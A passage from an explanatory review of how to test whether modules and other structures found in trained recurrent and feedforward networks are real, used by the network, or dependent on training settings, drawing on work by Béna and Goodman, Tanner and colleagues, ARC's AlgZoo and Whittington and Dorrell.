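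| Measurement artefact: the analysis creates the pattern | k-means finds two clusters in an undivided population | Run the same analysis on data that lack the structure |
| Idle structure: the pattern is real, but the network doesn't use it | A stimulus stays readable because of the initial weights | Remove or change the pattern and measure performance |
| Setting-dependent mechanism: the pattern is real and the network uses it, but other settings lead to a different solution | tanh networks block a stimulus by saturating | Train again with other settings |

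Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a structure would pass the others. If removing a cluster ruins performance, the network uses that cluster, but training with a different activation function might still have produced a network without it. A pattern can also appear under every setting without contributing to performance in any of them, for example because every network started from similar random weights.

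### Untrained and shuffled networks

An untrained network shows how much of a result comes from the analysis and the architecture. Tolmachev and Engel found part of the contrast between activation functions in untrained networks. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found a more extreme case. They connected two recurrent modules of 100 tanh units and showed each one an image of a different handwritten digit to find out which digits each module could identify.

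A researcher can freeze the network, train a new readout on one module's activity, and test how accurately it identifies a digit, but this accuracy doesn't measure the effect of training. The readout did very well even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the activity still contained most of the image. Béna and Goodman solved this problem by adding a layer of five units between each module and its readout, and retraining only the connections after that layer. Five units can signal which digit is present but can't carry much of the image.

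Untrained networks can have functional modules too. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, gave the same input weights to networks with different random recurrent weights. The patterns of correlation between units were similar across these networks, with an average correlation of 0.47 between patterns. Some of the grouping in a trained network may therefore come from its input weights.

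A trained network may still use a structure that matches the baseline, because training can make use of something that was there from the start, as lazy networks do with their initial representation. A difference from a shuffled network can also mislead. Shuffling all the weights changes each unit's total connection strength, so a network with a few strongly connected units may differ from its shuffled version for that reason alone.

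### What a modularity score has to beat

Tanner and colleagues look for functional modules by computing the correlation between every pair of units and searching for the division with the highest Q. In a 100-unit network trained on a decision task, they also grouped the units by the similarity of their input weights. When they applied this grouping to the activity correlations, Q was 0.33, significantly higher than when they shuffled the group labels 1,000 times. (They report p < 10⁻¹⁵. A count of 1,000 shuffles can't support a value below about 0.001, so this figure presumably assumes a particular shape for the null distribution.)

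The result shows that input weights and activity are related, but not that there are gaps between the groups. Suppose many linear units receive two independent inputs of equal variance through random Gaussian weights. The correlation between two units is then the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Grouping the units by the signs of their two weights gives these average correlations:

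| Pair of units | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group | 0.81 |
| Neighbouring groups | 0 |
| Opposite groups | −0.81 |
| Any two groups after shuffling the labels | about 0 |

The grouping fits much better than shuffled labels, but the weight vectors point in all directions equally often, so no gaps separate the groups. Rotating the dividing lines by 30 degrees would give four different groups with the same averages. Tanner and colleagues studied small feedforward networks of this kind and concluded that the signs of the weights determine the module boundaries. If the units are linear, the signs fit well, but any other pair of perpendicular lines does too.

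A better null distribution would come from a smooth population with the same overall correlations, as in the ePAIRS test. Researchers could also repeat the search on random subsets of the units. The boundaries should stay in the same place if they follow real gaps and move if they divide a continuum.

### How separate must modules be before their functions separate?

A module that is clearly separated in the wiring may still have no function of its own. Béna and Goodman tested this in their 2025 paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. Their main network had two modules of 25 recurrent units, and each module received one digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore identify its own digit and send the other module a single bit, odd or even.

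Within each module, all the units were connected. Between the modules, the researchers allowed only a fraction p of the possible connections in each direction, which gives

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

if every connection counts equally.

| Connections in each direction, out of 625 | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 125 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 62 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

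They measured specialisation in three ways: by training a readout to identify each digit from one module, by silencing a module, and by checking how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed. They rescaled the readout's accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. The score is the difference between the rescaled accuracies for the two digits, averaged over the modules. If each module's readout identified its own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time, the rescaled values would be 0.9 and 0.5, and the score would be 0.4.

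All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and they rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. In the 2021 experiments with 100 units per module, two of the three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections remained in each direction.

A likely reason is that a few dozen connections can convey which digit it is, not just whether it is odd or even, and the loss doesn't penalise the extra information. Q also changes little over the range that matters. Going from 62 connections to 1 greatly reduces what the modules can exchange but raises Q by only 0.09.

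The threshold doesn't carry over directly to other networks. The highest possible Q is 0.5 for two equal modules and 0.75 for four, so a score of 0.45 is near the maximum in the first case but well below it in the second. Input design also matters. When both modules received both digits, the number of units per module mattered more than the number of connections, and specialisation appeared once a single module was too small to identify both digits. A higher Q, as in the spatially embedded networks, does not by itself show that the modules have separate functions.

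A low specialisation score can be a measurement artefact. In the main design, each module had its own readout, and the more confident module decided the answer. One module often made the decisions while the other supplied context. The researchers acknowledge that this is arguably a division of labour, but their measures did not detect it because the deciding module could identify both digits.

The timing of the measurement also matters. In a version with a shared readout, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange signals over many connections, and it kept falling if the inputs were noisy. When only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent that digit. A researcher who measured only the end of the trial could conclude that the modules had never specialised.

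### Removing units and connections

Tanner and colleagues used lesions to test whether the modules in their decision network contributed to its performance. The network received two noisy streams of numbers and had to report which had the higher mean. Two of its four functional modules followed the accumulated difference between the streams, in opposite directions. When they cut the readout connections from the module tuned to stream 1, accuracy fell to nearly zero on trials where stream 1 was correct and stayed the same on the others. Cutting the other module's readout connections had the opposite effect.

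They also tested the recurrent connections in 100 networks. They split the units into two groups by their input weights, applied a strong constant input to one stream, and removed the largest positive connections within one group. Removing these connections weakened the network's response to that group's stream but had little effect on its response to the other.

These modules clearly contribute to the task, but lesioning a continuous population could give the same result. Suppose the units' preferences p are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a unit's activity is max(0, p) on trials for choice 1 and max(0, −p) on trials for choice 2. Silencing every unit with positive p removes all the activity for choice 1 and none for choice 2, even though the preferences have no gap at zero. To test the boundary between modules, a researcher would have to compare these lesions with equally large ones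 that split the population at other points.

Another analysis by Tanner and colleagues doesn't require a boundary. They removed one unit at a time and measured how this changed the network's next step from 625 starting states. Units with more similar activity tended to have more similar effects when removed. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.59 in a network that had to remember a go or no-go signal, but only 0.26 in one trained on the decision task, so similarity of activity accounted for about 35% and 7% of the variation in similarity of effects.

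Lesioning a unit doesn't always reveal its function. If two identical units can each push the output past its threshold, removing only one has no effect. Activity with little variance can also control the output, as in the amplifying chain, so the size of a signal is a poor guide to what to remove.

Setting a unit to zero may cause damage unrelated to the information it carries. In a non-negative code, a unit with activity *a* + 1 gives its targets a constant input of 1 as well as the variable *a*. Setting the unit to zero removes both, and its targets may then receive inputs that never occurred in training. Holding the unit at its average activity removes the variable but keeps the constant input. The 2025 paper also cites earlier work showing that single lesions can mislead, even when two lesions have opposite effects.

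### Unfamiliar inputs

Inputs outside the training range can reveal a difference in mechanism, as strong irrelevant stimuli did in the ReLU and tanh networks. But different behaviour doesn't always mean a different mechanism. Suppose two ReLU networks inhibit irrelevant units, one with strength 1 and the other with strength 5. A stimulus of 3 gets through in the first but not the second. A researcher who tested only that value might group the second network with the tanh networks.

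Testing a range of stimulus strengths would show that both ReLU networks let the stimulus through once it is strong enough. The evidence is strongest when the researcher uses a proposed mechanism to predict the shape of the whole curve before running the test. The original task doesn't specify the right answer for unfamiliar inputs, so a difference between two networks on these inputs doesn't make either one the better solution.

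### Ninety networks and one score

Researchers can test for setting-dependent mechanisms by training networks under several settings, with several seeds for each. In an invented experiment, a researcher trains networks on one task with three activation functions, three strengths of an L1 weight penalty and ten seeds for each combination, 90 networks in all. The average Q for each combination is:

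| | No penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Softplus | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| tanh | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Within each combination, Q has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. Analysis of variance divides the total squared deviation from the overall average, 0.32, among the factors:

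1. For the activation function, the deviations of the three row averages are 0.06, 0.04 and −0.10. Their squares add up to 0.0152, and each row has 30 networks, so the contribution is 0.456.
2. For the penalty, the same calculation with the column averages gives 0.234.
3. The nine combinations together contribute 0.742. Subtracting the two previous amounts leaves 0.052 for the interaction, which is the extent to which the effect of the penalty depends on the activation function.
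4. The differences between seeds contribute 81 × 0.05² = 0.203. (The 81 comes from nine combinations with nine degrees of freedom each.)

| Factor | Share of the variance, all 90 networks | Share without the strong penalty, 60 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 48% | 54% |
| Penalty | 25% | 4% |
| Interaction | 6% | 4% |
| Seed | 21% | 38% |

Leaving out one penalty strength reduces the penalty's share of the variance from 25% to 4%, although the networks themselves haven't changed. The shares therefore depend on the chosen range of settings as much as on the networks. The same problem affects the success rate in Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep of grid-cell networks. An important difference can also account for only a small share. The interaction accounts for only 6% of the variance, but the strong penalty raises Q by 0.18 in ReLU networks and by 0.04 in tanh networks.

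If the researcher had instead trained 90 tanh networks without a penalty, Q would have clustered around 0.21, and the researcher would have had no sign that it could be 0.48. Training with more seeds makes the average for one setting more precise but gives no information about other settings.

The experiment also can't show how much of the average Q of 0.32 comes from the task, because every network had the same task. A comparison with untrained networks with the same settings would show how much Q rises during training, but some of that rise may come from the penalty. To measure the task's effect, the researcher has to repeat the design with at least one other task and compare which units group together, because Q could stay the same even if the groups change.

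One random seed usually sets the initial input, recurrent and readout weights, so a difference between seeds could come from any of them. Tanner and colleagues separated some of these causes by training 50 networks with the same initial input weights and 50 with different ones. The networks that started with the same input weights had more similar modules, and using the same initial readout weights as well increased the similarity further.

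Part of this effect comes from labelling, because two networks with different input weights could contain equivalent modules with differently numbered units. Matching units by their activity before comparing the modules would separate this labelling effect from real differences between the modules.

### Predicting a network's accuracy from its weights

Most of these tests start with a structure that somebody has noticed, and people tend to notice tidy structures. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks for researchers to practise on, suggests a criterion that doesn't depend on tidiness. The center judges an explanation of a network by how well it predicts the network's loss or accuracy from the structure of the weights, without running the network on examples.

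The recurrent networks that ARC discusses read a list of random numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. They have ReLU units without constant inputs. With d units and n numbers, a network has d + d² + dn parameters:

| Units | Numbers | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
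| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no adequate estimate |

In the smallest network, the answer depends only on the sign of one quantity, which is a piecewise linear function of the two input numbers. The input plane therefore divides into wedges, each with its own linear rule. In all but two wedges, the sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In those two, the rule is almost exactly proportional to the difference between the numbers, and errors occur only in a sliver where the numbers are nearly equal. The width of this sliver implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate by testing examples would take tens of thousands of them.

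ARC also counts how much an explanation takes for granted. Checking something that had an even chance of being true adds one bit of "surprise". For the smallest network, the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, a comparison of coefficients in four wedges adds 4, and the near-perfect match in the other two adds about 22. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, and judges that this total of about 40 bits plausibly meets the standard. Without such a limit, someone could "explain" any network by listing what it does in every wedge.

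ARC only partly explained the largest network. It found five units that formed a nearly isolated circuit, some of which tracked the largest number seen so far, leaving out particular positions. Using this idea, the researchers hand-built a 22-unit network that was 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 units had dense connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the hand-built one. They could not use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately, and say that matching the efficiency of random sampling on such a network would be a major research breakthrough.

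One reader of the post then fitted a simple formula that explained 99.2% of the variance in the activity of four units, but could only partly explain how the weights produced this behaviour. Another reported that removing almost any unit severely reduced accuracy. Together, these findings were still not enough to predict the network's performance.

A looser version of the criterion could apply to functional modules. Tanner and colleagues replaced each unit's activity with the average activity of its module. These averages had a correlation of about 0.7 with the original activity, which leaves roughly half of the variance unexplained. Measuring the network's accuracy when it runs on these averages would show whether the modules capture the part of the activity that the network uses.

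ARC's criterion is a demanding test for measurement artefacts and for structure the network doesn't use, but it doesn't show which mechanisms depend on the settings. A perfect explanation of one ReLU network would not explain how a tanh network solves the same task.

### Are the constraints part of the explanation?

One view is that a structure that appears only under some settings reveals little about the task, even if it passes every other test. If replacing tanh with softplus creates clusters while the task stays the same, the task alone can't explain them. A researcher who finds similar clusters in a brain can't assume that the brain has them because it performs that task.

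Whittington and Dorrell want to explain why brains learn particular algorithms, so they treat biological constraints as part of the explanation. They distinguish details that only keep a network working from those that restrict what it can compute. They compare this to a computer, where the chemical treatment of silicon is vital but doesn't favour any particular program, while limited memory rules some programs out. They place non-negative firing and energy limits in the restrictive group, and tentatively suggest that spikes, dendrites and the proteins inside cells usually matter less for the choice of algorithm.

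One of their examples shows that a constraint can change the algorithm as well as its appearance. A feedforward ReLU network sorts four points into two classes. In two dimensions, the classes lie on opposite diagonals of a square, and a third dimension separates them by a distance Δ. When Δ is large, the network uses two hidden units to read the third dimension. When Δ is small, it does not use that dimension and instead has one hidden unit for each point.

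The researchers who devised this task explained the switch by which of two solutions training learns faster. Whittington and Dorrell show that the amount of energy each solution uses also predicts the switch. The weights needed to read the third dimension grow as Δ shrinks, so at some point four units use less energy than two. Keeping Δ fixed and varying the strength of the penalty would help to separate these explanations.

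They also cite a finding that, under weight regularisation, the function a linear network computes determines its internal configuration. With a squared penalty, the function can determine the configuration only up to a rotation, so the finding doesn't extend to the selectivity of single units.

Every network needs some activation function and some starting weights, so none is free of settings. If we credited the task only with structures that survive every possible choice of settings, very little would remain, since even the stable fixed points of flip-flop networks can disappear. It is more useful to state the conditions in the claim, for example that given non-negative units and a penalty on activity, this task favours separate units for these variables. A researcher can test such a claim by keeping the constraints fixed and changing the task. Dorrell and colleagues did this by removing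 combinations of extreme values, and found that the units mixed the variables more.

The claim that a structure emerges under certain constraints explains something about brains only if there is evidence for those constraints apart from the structure itself. Non-negativity has such evidence, because a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. The centre-surround targets in grid-cell models had much less, because real place cells don't have inhibitory surrounds.

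Energy costs are an intermediate case. Firing and strong connections use energy, but Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that nobody knows the exact form of the brain's penalty. Its form and strength can both determine whether trained units specialise, so a researcher can still adjust them until the network looks right. Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated", partly because testing it requires knowing what a brain area computes, which is rarely clear in areas such as vision. Researchers would have much less freedom to adjust the penalty if they first chose it to match average firing rates and then used it to predict the selectivity of the same neurons.
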